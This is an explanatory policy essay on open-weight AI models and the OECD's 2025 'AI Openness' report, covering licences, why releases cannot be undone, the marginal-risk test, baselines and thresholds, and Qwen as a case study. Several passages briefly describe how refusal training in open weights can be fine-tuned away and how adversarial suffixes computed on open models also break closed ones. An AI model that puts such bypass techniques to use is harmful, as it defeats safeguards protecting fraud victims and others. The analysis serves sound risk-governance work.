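# Open-weight AI models and the OECD approach to weighing their benefits and risks

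## What open-weight models are and why a release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained weights the public can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run, study and change the model without asking the developer. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and people can use it only through a service such as a chat website. Governments and developers disagree about when publishing weights is wise. *AI Openness* (2025), a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, advises them to judge each release by the benefits and risks it adds to what people can already do.

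The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from China, chiefly from Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the likely leaders to test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It planned to add Kimi K3 once that model's weights were released. Other well-known families, all listed by the consultancy Forrester, include Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and the models of the French company Mistral. OpenAI, which had kept its language models closed for years, published weights under the name gpt-oss in August 2025.

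### Weights, training, inference and fine-tuning

A spam filter with two weights is enough to show what these words mean. The filter counts how often "prize" and "meeting" occur in an email, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results:

score = w₁ × (count of "prize") + w₂ × (count of "meeting")

If the score is above zero, the filter blocks the email.

Both weights start at zero, and training sets them. A training program runs the filter on emails that a person has labelled and corrects the weights after each mistake. When the filter lets spam through, the program adds that email's word counts to the weights, and when the filter blocks a genuine email, the program subtracts them. Say the first email is spam and contains "prize" twice and "meeting" not at all. It scores 0 and gets through, so the weights become 2 and 0. The second email is genuine and contains "prize" once and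 "meeting" three times. It scores 2 and the filter wrongly blocks it, so the weights become 1 and −3. The filter now classifies both emails correctly, and training stops.

Inference is running the finished model. A new email with "prize" four times and "meeting" once scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the filter blocks it. If the user organises raffles and the email was genuine, they can fine-tune the filter, which means training the finished model further on new data, in this case that one email. The program subtracts the email's word counts from the weights, which become −3 for "prize" and −4 for "meeting", and the raffle email gets through. The original spam now scores −6 and gets through too, although nobody intended to undo the earlier training.

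A large language model has billions of weights and a far more elaborate formula than the two-weight filter, but its developer also sets the weights by correcting errors, and later training can also disturb the results of earlier training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. Unlike the filter, an advanced model is expensive to train, and few organisations have the computing power to do it from scratch. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result without repeating that spending.

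### Why "open source" misleads

The program that multiplies the counts and adds them up is source code, which is instructions that a programmer wrote and another programmer can read. A different program produced the numbers 1 and −3 by running on two emails. The OECD makes the same distinction for large models, and concludes that calling weights "open source" is misleading because they are not source code. A person can learn very little by reading them. Large models do memorise fragments of their training text, which attackers can sometimes extract, but nobody can work out the full dataset or the developer's choices by reading the weights.

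The term "open source" comes from software, where its founders defined it in 1998 as software that anyone may read, change and pass on for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition, tests licences against ten criteria. An AI model has at least two bodies of source code, one for training and one for inference, and a developer can publish either without the other. Withholding the inference code gives little protection, because a competent programmer with the weights and a description of the model's architecture can write a substitute. The OSI has tried to extend its definition to AI by requiring freedom to use, study, modify and share the whole system. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, has proposed its own definition, but neither has settled what counts as open-source AI. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026)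 records that the OSI's definition did not gain support and that usage has moved from "open source" to "open weight".

Marketing was part of the trouble. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Model Openness Framework* of "openwashing", which means advertising a model as open source when the developer has released little beyond the weights or has attached restrictive terms. Meta's Llama is the usual example. The European Open Source AI Index grades models on what their developers disclose. It rates almost nothing about Llama as open except the weights, which it calls "the most inscrutable component", and rates the OLMo models of the research institute AllenAI as much more open.

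### Degrees of openness

Developers have a range of options between secrecy and full publication. DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model entirely private. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. A developer can also stage a release, starting with a few testers and widening access as it learns how people use the model. Some developers let only approved applicants download the weights, while others let anyone download them. GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, is fully open, and the OECD cites it as a model with public training code, inference code, weights and documentation.

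The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts the open end of this range into three classes, each including everything in the one before it. The requirements below come from *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) by LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI branch.

| Class | What the developer must publish | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report or paper, evaluation results, short descriptions of the model and its data | Use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, or build a product on it |
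| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, testing and inference, the evaluation data and supporting software | Understand the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, weights from intermediate stages and a full research paper | Audit the model from end to end and train a similar one |

The OECD's summary of Class II as including "key datasets" is a little imprecise, because the specification requires evaluation data at that level and training data only at Class I.

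The classes measure how complete a release is, but a model gets no class if its developer restricts how people may use any required component. White and colleagues therefore count GPT-J as open but give no class to BLOOM or Llama 2, whose licences rule out certain uses. Developers classify their own models, and the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims.

The framework's classes help researchers see what they can check or rebuild. They help much less with misuse, because someone who means harm needs the weights and won't be deterred by a missing dataset or a licence clause. For assessing misuse, the move from API access to downloadable weights matters more than any step between the classes.

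### What licences can and cannot restrict

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including commercial use, and require little more than crediting the author. Other licences require anyone who publishes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Some developers write their own licences, which may ban particular uses or forbid people to train other models on the model's outputs. A licence that bans particular uses does not meet the OSI's definition of open source, which rules out discrimination against any group of people or field of activity. A developer who wants to call a model open source therefore cannot use the licence to forbid military use, for example, although criminal law still applies to whoever runs the model.

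It is also unclear what common software licences achieve when developers apply them to weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, that most permissive software licences do not address the right to modify and redistribute data, and that a developer might in principle demand royalties once many people depend on a model. They call this an untested grey area. The Linux Foundation (2026) has since issued version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. NVIDIA plans to use it for future releases of its open model families, including Nemotron. In August 2026 the foundation asked the OSI to approve the licence. Dolan, writing for the foundation in *For Approval*, affirms that the terms exclude no person or field of use.

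Enforcement is the larger weakness of licences. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence at all. Where a licence exists, it may give the developer grounds to sue an offender it can find, but it does not prevent the offender from running the model.

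### Why a release cannot be undone

When a fraudster asks a closed model to write messages in the voice of a victim's relatives, each request goes to the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor traffic and notice the pattern. A filter, often a smaller model that checks requests and answers, can stop a message before the fraudster sees it, and the developer can ban the account. If the fraudster has found a wording that gets past the safeguards, the developer can patch them for every user of the service. If the model proves too dangerous to offer, the developer can withdraw it. The developer can also inspect the data that customers upload to fine-tune a closed model through an API.

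Now suppose the fraudster has downloaded the weights and runs them on a private machine. The developer sees no requests and has no account to ban. It may have published a filter to go with the model, and a careful business may use it, but the fraudster can leave it out. The developer can still publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. The OECD observes that some will not, because they lack the skill or resources or want to keep a function that the update would remove, and the old weights will still work. To withdraw the model, the developer can only take down its own download page.

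A company that hosts an open-weight model as a service can still monitor, filter and ban its own customers. But AISI objects that nobody can apply those measures to every copy, and it describes the loss of that ability as permanent.

One safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is released with the weights because its effect is stored in them. People who have the weights can change them and remove the refusals. AISI judges refusal training "often easily reversible" under these conditions, and reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models.

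In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The missed test does not prove that WizardLM 2 was harmful, but the case shows that a developer can fail to withdraw a model even when it acts within hours.

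A later dispute over Google's Gemma is weaker evidence. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, after Gemma produced a false claim about US senator Marsha Blackburn. Developers could still reach it by API. Blackburn replied that the removal did nothing about the hundreds of applications into which developers had already copied the weights, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), but this is one party's account. Google closed one point of access and did not attempt a recall, so the episode mainly illustrates that a developer's own website has little to do with where an open-weight model runs.

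Because an open-weight release cannot be undone, the developer has to find serious problems beforehand, including any that depend on fine-tuning by strangers. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it after release and correct a misjudgement the next day. This difference matters more for a highly capable model than for a simple spam filter. AISI also counts permanence as a benefit, because a business or laboratory can build on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

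### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Irrevocable release is hard to reconcile with the safety principle in the OECD AI Principles. The Principles, formally the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the safety principle, there should now be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Someone who runs an open-weight model can do this for their own copy, but the developer cannot do it for every copy.

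The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative with fifteen founding members and merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. According to its page *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it now has 46 member countries plus the European Union. China is not a member. GPAI approved *AI Openness* in June 2025, and the OECD's staff published it that August. OECD Decisions are legally binding on member states, while Recommendations such as the AI Principles carry only a political commitment from adhering governments to try to follow them. *AI Openness* is an analytical report and creates no legal or political obligations for states or developers.

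## The OECD's 2025 report and its test for releasing a model

*AI Openness* took almost two years to write. The OECD's Working Party on AI Governance discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024. GPAI discussed the text that December and approved it six months later. Elizabeth Seger of Oxford University wrote an early version, which OECD staff then developed. Partly in response to national delegations, the staff narrowed the subject to generative foundation models, which are general-purpose models that produce text, images or other content. They also made changes after the approval, since the published text mentions gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Some of the evidence predates ChatGPT. The passage on cyberattacks, for example, cites papers from 2020 and 2021.

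### A count of models on sale

According to the OECD, about 55 per cent of the foundation models on sale through an API in April 2025 were open-weight. Customers could download these models themselves, but they pay for API access so that a cloud company supplies the hardware. OECD staff compile the figure from the public price lists of 51 cloud providers, in a database they call experimental, and they count each model once however many people use it. The executive summary describes open-weight models as "over half of the market", which a reader could easily take for a share of use or revenue, but the data measure only the share of models on offer.

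The count also omits copies that people run privately on their own machines and modified versions that other developers publish. These uses distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, so the 55 per cent figure measures what companies can rent and is of little use for judging what changes when a model's weights are released. The OECD acknowledges that the database may underrepresent some providers because of access restrictions in countries such as China. It recommends further research into who uses open-weight models and why.

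### Benefits and risks

The OECD lists eleven benefits of open-weight models, in no particular order. Several concern cost and competition. Developers can build on an existing model instead of starting from scratch, more people can learn to work with advanced models, and customers can choose from more suppliers. A later OECD paper associates open-source AI activity with economic growth, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Other benefits concern control. An organisation can keep sensitive data on its own computers, and a device can run a small model without an internet connection. Open weights also help research. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and researchers can change the weights directly, which some studies of why models behave as they do require. The OECD adds that a shortage of computing power, data or skilled people may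 limit all these benefits.

Some of the risks on the OECD's list arise because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, which makes it hard to monitor use and correct faults. The weights may also contain memorised training text, including passages from copyrighted books or personal records. Criminals can fine-tune a model to write phishing messages or to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The OECD also worries that agents, which are models that act on their own using outside tools such as a web browser, may interact in ways that are unpredictable and hard to trace to anyone.

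Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers have used the weights of open models to compute "adversarial suffixes", strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. The same strings can work on closed models. An assessment limited to misuse of the published model will miss this risk.

Cybersecurity and CSAM appear on both lists. Security teams can legally rehearse attacks with the tools real attackers would use, but small open-weight models also help criminals automate phishing. Researchers who can examine a model and its training data may discover why it produces abusive images, but the OECD also cites research linking the release of image-model weights to a significant rise in such images.

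The OECD calls some risks speculative, such as the misuse of open-weight models in biology or chemistry, for which it considers the evidence inconclusive. Developers have since become more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts guided, records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would provide such help, so "speculative" is still a fair word for an actual attack, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it before the risk is known.

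### The marginal test

The two lists contain no magnitudes, so nobody can reach a decision by comparing their lengths. The OECD instead recommends assessing each release "on the margin", which means asking what it adds to closed models and existing technology. It explains the test in words, but a formula makes the parts easier to see:

net effect = (benefit with the release − benefit from the best alternative) − (risk with the release − risk at the baseline)

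A positive result favours publishing the weights.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records that must not leave the building. It cannot use a closed model that runs on the developer's computers, so its staff spend 1,000 hours a year writing the summaries. If an open-weight model would cut this to 400 hours, releasing it adds a benefit of 600 hours a year. A travel agency has no such restriction and can already use a closed model through an API, so it benefits from the release only if the open-weight model is cheaper.

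The OECD also advises decision-makers to look for other ways of getting the same benefit. If the developer could supply the weights to hospitals under contract, the hospital would save its 600 hours without a public release. Developers may also be able to reduce a risk without withholding the weights. The OECD wants them to count the benefits that people lose when the weights stay private, too.

To assess a model's risks, the developer has to decide which version to examine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by fine-tuning. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a large model's safeguards, but can download a copy from a professional team that has removed them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer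 of the GLM models.

The weakest part of the formula is that it subtracts harms from benefits. Hours of saved work and victims of fraud, for example, have no common unit, and the OECD does not propose one. Someone still has to judge whether the benefit is worth the harm, and two governments with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

### Six steps for estimating the added risk

For the risk half of the test, the OECD draws on a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which publish or host open models. They adapted the method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack before deciding how to defend against it. Applied to fraudulent emails, the six steps are:

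1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency would work differently.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before open-weight models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If spam filters catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, an open-weight model may add little.
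5. Consider how easily people could defend against whatever risk is new. They might improve the filters, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including how quickly models will improve and how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. For instance, a study might show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the internet.

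The OECD's 2025 report then applied this reasoning to two cases. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had other tools, its authors knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. It judged the marginal risk to be considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). People could already make such pictures with image-editing software, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, ran on an ordinary laptop and had already caused documented harm.

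These opposite verdicts are a good reason to assess each misuse separately, since a single score for "the risk of open models" would have hidden both. However, the cybersecurity verdict describes the models of early 2024 and was conditional on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reports of criminals using AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and detailed. Assessments of this kind need to be dated, and repeated when models improve.

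Kapoor and colleagues also explain that their method covers only deliberate misuse of kinds that people have already thought of, and does not count the downsides of keeping a model closed. Most importantly for the OECD, they say that it is not a complete framework for release decisions, because it offers no way of weighing benefits against risks. The OECD added the missing considerations to its advice, but not a method for weighing them.

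Evidence has also remained limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask groups of 100 volunteers to play fraudsters. Each group uses a different tool, and the researchers count how many volunteers deceive a test subject. In the group using a new open-weight model, 40 succeed. The risk the model adds depends on which other group the researchers compare this one with.

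| Baseline | Successes out of 100 with the baseline tool | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 | 30 |
| Closed model with filters | 25 | 15 |
| Best earlier open-weight model | 38 | 2 |

If a government will tolerate five extra successes, the release fails when the new model is compared with a search engine or a closed model, but passes when it is compared with the earlier open model. The new model is equally useful to fraudsters in all three rows.

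The comparison with a search engine shows how much this kind of AI helps fraudsters. The comparison with a closed model shows the effect of publishing weights instead of offering a service. The last row shows what this release changes when people can already download something similar. That figure will usually be the smallest, and it is the most relevant one for a developer deciding whether its own release matters.

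A blog post on the OECD's website suggests that the marginal risk may be relatively small if closed commercial systems already make a model's capabilities widely accessible. This does not follow if the closed system's safeguards work. In the invented experiment, the closed model may write emails as convincing as the open one's, but its filters block some fraudsters. But Kapoor and colleagues also argue that safeguards on closed models fail, so an analyst should measure how well they work instead of assuming that closed models are safe. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented case up to December 2025.

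Companies already use this freedom of choice. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company safety policies, lists human performance, the technology of an earlier year and the company's own previous model among the possible baselines. GovAI considers marginal comparison sensible in general, but reports that some policies now allow companies to relax their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds such a provision in Google DeepMind's policy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open and closed models when assessing it. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a model with a world before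 modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

A developer could also bias the result by using different baselines for benefits and risks. If it measures benefits against a world without AI and risks against an open model released last month, almost any release will look worthwhile. Using the same baseline for both would prevent this.

### The boiling frog effect

Comparing each new model with the latest open model can mislead, even when each comparison is honest, because the baseline becomes more permissive each time. People come to accept a total risk that they would have rejected at the start. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly warming water. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the OECD cites, made the same argument in January 2025.

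If total risk starts at 100, in arbitrary units, and each of eight releases raises it by 10 per cent, the total after n releases is 100 × 1.1ⁿ.

| Release | Risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 121.0 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 133.1 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 146.4 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 161.1 |
| 6 | 16.1 | 177.2 |
| 7 | 17.7 | 194.9 |
| 8 | 19.5 | 214.4 |

A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor may approve eight successive 10 per cent increases in risk, although together they more than double it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this way of approving open-weight releases "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

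Risk does not have to compound like this. If the second model can do no more than the first, criminals gain little from having both, and better defences can reduce the total risk between releases. But reviewers cannot tell whether total risk is rising or falling unless they estimate it.

Stating increases in absolute units would help a little. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the table, the eighth release adds almost twice as much risk as the first, although both add 10 per cent. A cap of 15 units per release would stop the sixth release. But a developer could get round the cap by splitting one large advance into several small releases.

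A fixed baseline would be harder to evade. If a government compared every release with the original 100 and allowed a rise of 50 per cent, the first four would pass and the fifth would fail. But a fixed baseline does not account for what other developers have released since it was set. If a rival has already published a model as capable as the fifth, refusing the fifth may hardly reduce the risk, and people lose whatever benefits it would have added.

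An absolute ceiling of 200 would admit seven releases and stop the eighth. This is mathematically the same as a fixed baseline with an allowance of 100 per cent, but a ceiling is based on how much harm a society is willing to accept rather than on the technology of a particular year. To apply a ceiling, a government would have to estimate total risk, which GovAI considers harder than estimating marginal risk. It would also have to explain to the eighth developer why the first seven could use up the whole allowance.

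An open-weight release is permanent, so a government also has to act before the total risk reaches the ceiling. If it finds after the eighth release that the risk is 214, it can only strengthen defences or restrict later releases. The ceiling therefore needs a safety margin, which could be smaller for closed models.

The marginal test remains the best way to find out what one release changes. These rules would supplement it with a check on total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

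### What other OECD instruments add

The OECD recommends "a more holistic and adaptive risk framework" to address the boiling frog effect, but *AI Openness* does not contain one. Other OECD work provides parts of such a framework.

In 2023 the OECD described a general cycle for managing AI risk: defining the system and its context, assessing the risks, treating them, and governing the process throughout. An assessment of total risk would fit into the second stage. Treating the risks is harder once the developer has published a model's weights.

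The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. It is one of the few tools that could detect a rise in total harm, which a comparison between two models cannot do. However, incidents are hard to trace to open-weight models. A news report about a fake image may not identify the model that produced it, and developers have no record of how their models are used on private computers.

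The G7 group of wealthy democracies began the Hiroshima Process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code, including how they assess risks and report incidents. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed submissions from 20 organisations, while the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page puts the number of first-round reports at 25. A simpler version followed in May 2026, and the OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The answers could show whether a developer tests its models before publishing the weights. But participation is voluntary, and a description of a company's general practices does not establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

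The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD published in 2026, comes closest to a full process. It asks companies to adopt policies, identify possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help to repair harm where appropriate. It applies to companies that deploy AI systems through any channel, "including the distribution of open-source software", so giving a model away does not exempt a developer. It also covers companies that modify and redeploy a model, which matters because much of the risk of open weights arises after someone else changes them.

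The guidance is limited as a test for release because it is voluntary and companies set their own thresholds for tolerable risk. Two developers can therefore follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about similar models. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomes the emphasis on consulting affected people. But in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it criticises the guidance's lack of detailed examples of harms to human rights, workers and the environment.

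### Thresholds, duties and licences

*AI Openness* does not specify how much added risk should lead a developer to withhold weights. Critics can fairly call this a serious gap, because a developer that wants to publish can describe almost any increase as small. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Few developers have filled the gap themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores every company below 25 per cent on whether it defines acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

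Tse and colleagues propose three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict the release or make it gradual, perhaps starting with approved users. The developer does not publish a red-zone model until after reassessing it. To place a model, the developer considers what it can do, who might misuse it, where people might use it and how well society could withstand the harm. Because society's ability to withstand harm varies, a model could be acceptable in one year or country but not in another, although published weights cross borders freely.

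The zones are more specific than the OECD's advice, but they still depend on an overall judgement without a numerical limit. One of the two organisations behind them also publishes open-weight models. Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and require the most intensive testing for a model that surpasses them. Because the best closed models keep improving, this comparison is vulnerable to the boiling frog effect. Tse and colleagues try to correct for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk has changed the threshold for release.

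The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also sets no threshold, but it is firmer than the OECD about what developers should do before a release. It says they should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, and that the usual tests for closed models are not enough because bad actors can fine-tune an open one. For models too weak to be dangerous, it says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It describes some precautions as promising. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete dangerous versions, which hinders many casual users. According to the report, it is still uncertain how well technical safeguards for open-weight models work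 against real attackers.

The OECD's failure to assign duties may be a bigger problem than the lack of a number. It asks "developers and other relevant stakeholders" to weigh benefits against risks, but does not specify who must carry out the assessment, who should check it or who is accountable for mistakes. In practice the developer decides, and it has a reason to judge its own model leniently, because it gains customers and reputation from a popular release while other people suffer most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. As a modest first step, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers publish both the precautions they have taken and those they expect from people who build on their models.

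The OECD left licensing out because of its legal complexity, though it acknowledged that licences affect both beneficial and harmful uses. The omission distorts the test's assessment of benefits more than its assessment of risks, because a fraudster will ignore a licence, while a law-abiding company gains nothing from a model it may not use commercially. Two releases with identical weights but different licences can therefore have very different benefits and nearly the same risk of misuse.

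## Qwen: what businesses, states and researchers gain from open weights

Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, has published the weights of more than 460 models in its Qwen family, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers build on Qwen more than on any other family, so it is a good test case for the benefits the OECD lists. Hugging Face counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives (models made by modifying a Qwen model), compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Developers upload about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, according to the same report.

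Alibaba claims higher figures of over 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. The two download totals may cover different periods, and Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope.

Both totals count downloads, not users. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same model every night therefore adds a download each time, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers adds only one. This way of counting raises the totals of small models most. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models of six rival developers combined, including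 OpenAI and Mistral.

Derivatives are better evidence of innovation, because making them takes work. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

### From Qwen to Singapore's national model

Singapore's government started the SEA-LION project in 2023 to develop language models for Southeast Asia. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, describes it as one of two projects in a S$70 million national programme and says it does not aim to compete with the world's leading models. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, switched from Meta's models to Qwen in November 2025. According to TechNode (2025), the first Qwen-based version was trained on an extra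 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Southeast Asian text.

AI Singapore describes a later version, from May 2026, in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. It started with a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and trained it to imitate a Qwen model almost fifteen times as large, a technique called distillation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "I would like a cup of", the large model might give "tea" 60 per cent and "coffee" 30 per cent. The small model learns to reproduce these percentages, which contain more information than the single word "tea". The training examples were in English and seven regional languages, including Burmese, Malay and Tamil.

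The team also merged models. The simplest way to do this is to average the corresponding weights of two versions of a model, so that a weight of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6. The merged model can combine abilities from both. AI Singapore then tested the model in the regional languages, using some English tests that its linguists and native speakers had translated and adapted. It published the new weights under the permissive MIT licence.

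Merging requires the weights. Distillation is possible through an API, but many closed services return only the finished text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and their terms often forbid customers from training rival models on the output. AI Singapore also needed the right to publish what it had made.

It published the model with a warning that it "has not been aligned for safety" and that users should do their own safety training. An organisation that adapts an open-weight model can thus pass responsibility for safeguards on to people who may have less money and expertise.

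There is less evidence of what people have built with SEA-LION. Tan reports that over 200 teams registered for a contest to build tools with models such as SEA-LION for healthcare, finance, education and public services. But the contest took place before the switch to Qwen, and the registrations don't show whether any team has a product in use.

Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to make Thomson-1, a model that will review documents, a task the company previously gave to Anthropic's Claude. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) also describes Harvey, a legal technology company that built its newest model on Kimi K3. In Harvey's own comparison, the model does better than the leading American models on complex legal tasks.

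The SEA-LION family also includes models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, according to IMDA, the Singaporean agency that co-launched the programme. Singapore would therefore still have had a national model without Qwen, though perhaps a weaker one, so the marginal benefit of Qwen's release is smaller than it first appears. Singapore would have lost much more if every developer had kept its weights private.

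### Prices and savings

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90 per cent less to use than closed models with the same benchmark scores. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. Competition helps to explain the gap, because some open-weight models had more than 20 hosts, while only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model.

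Customers nevertheless bought mostly closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and over 95 per cent of the revenue. They estimated that OpenRouter customers could have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025 by switching to open models wherever these were cheaper and had better benchmark scores.

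OpenRouter handles slightly less than 1 per cent of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled the result up. Their preferred estimate for the whole market is $24.8 billion a year, but their estimates range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the assumed size of the market. They also treat two models as interchangeable if their benchmark scores are similar. Customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign developer, and Nagle and Yue acknowledge that their data cannot separate these reasons. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open models.

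The $24.8 billion is a potential gain that customers have not yet realized. In the same study, Nagle and Yue calculated that between $350 million and $1.23 billion of value would be lost if current users of open models had to switch to closed ones. This figure is more useful for the marginal test, but it probably understates the total benefit because it leaves out fine-tuned models and copies that people run on their own machines. It also takes the prices of closed models as given, although competition from open models may have reduced them.

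It is hard to establish whether open models have pushed down the prices of closed ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, with a sudden drop among closed models of middling ability. Competition may explain the drop, but the competitors could have been other closed models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) asserts that every major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed developers. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, which cost $0.55 per million input tokens when it appeared in early 2025, while OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. In that quarter, the study's ratio of prices for "reasoning" models (which work through a problem before answering) to prices for ordinary models fell from about 19 to 0.5. But the 0.5 is based on R1's own price, so it does not show that OpenAI cut its prices, and the ratio rose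 above 23 in the next quarter.

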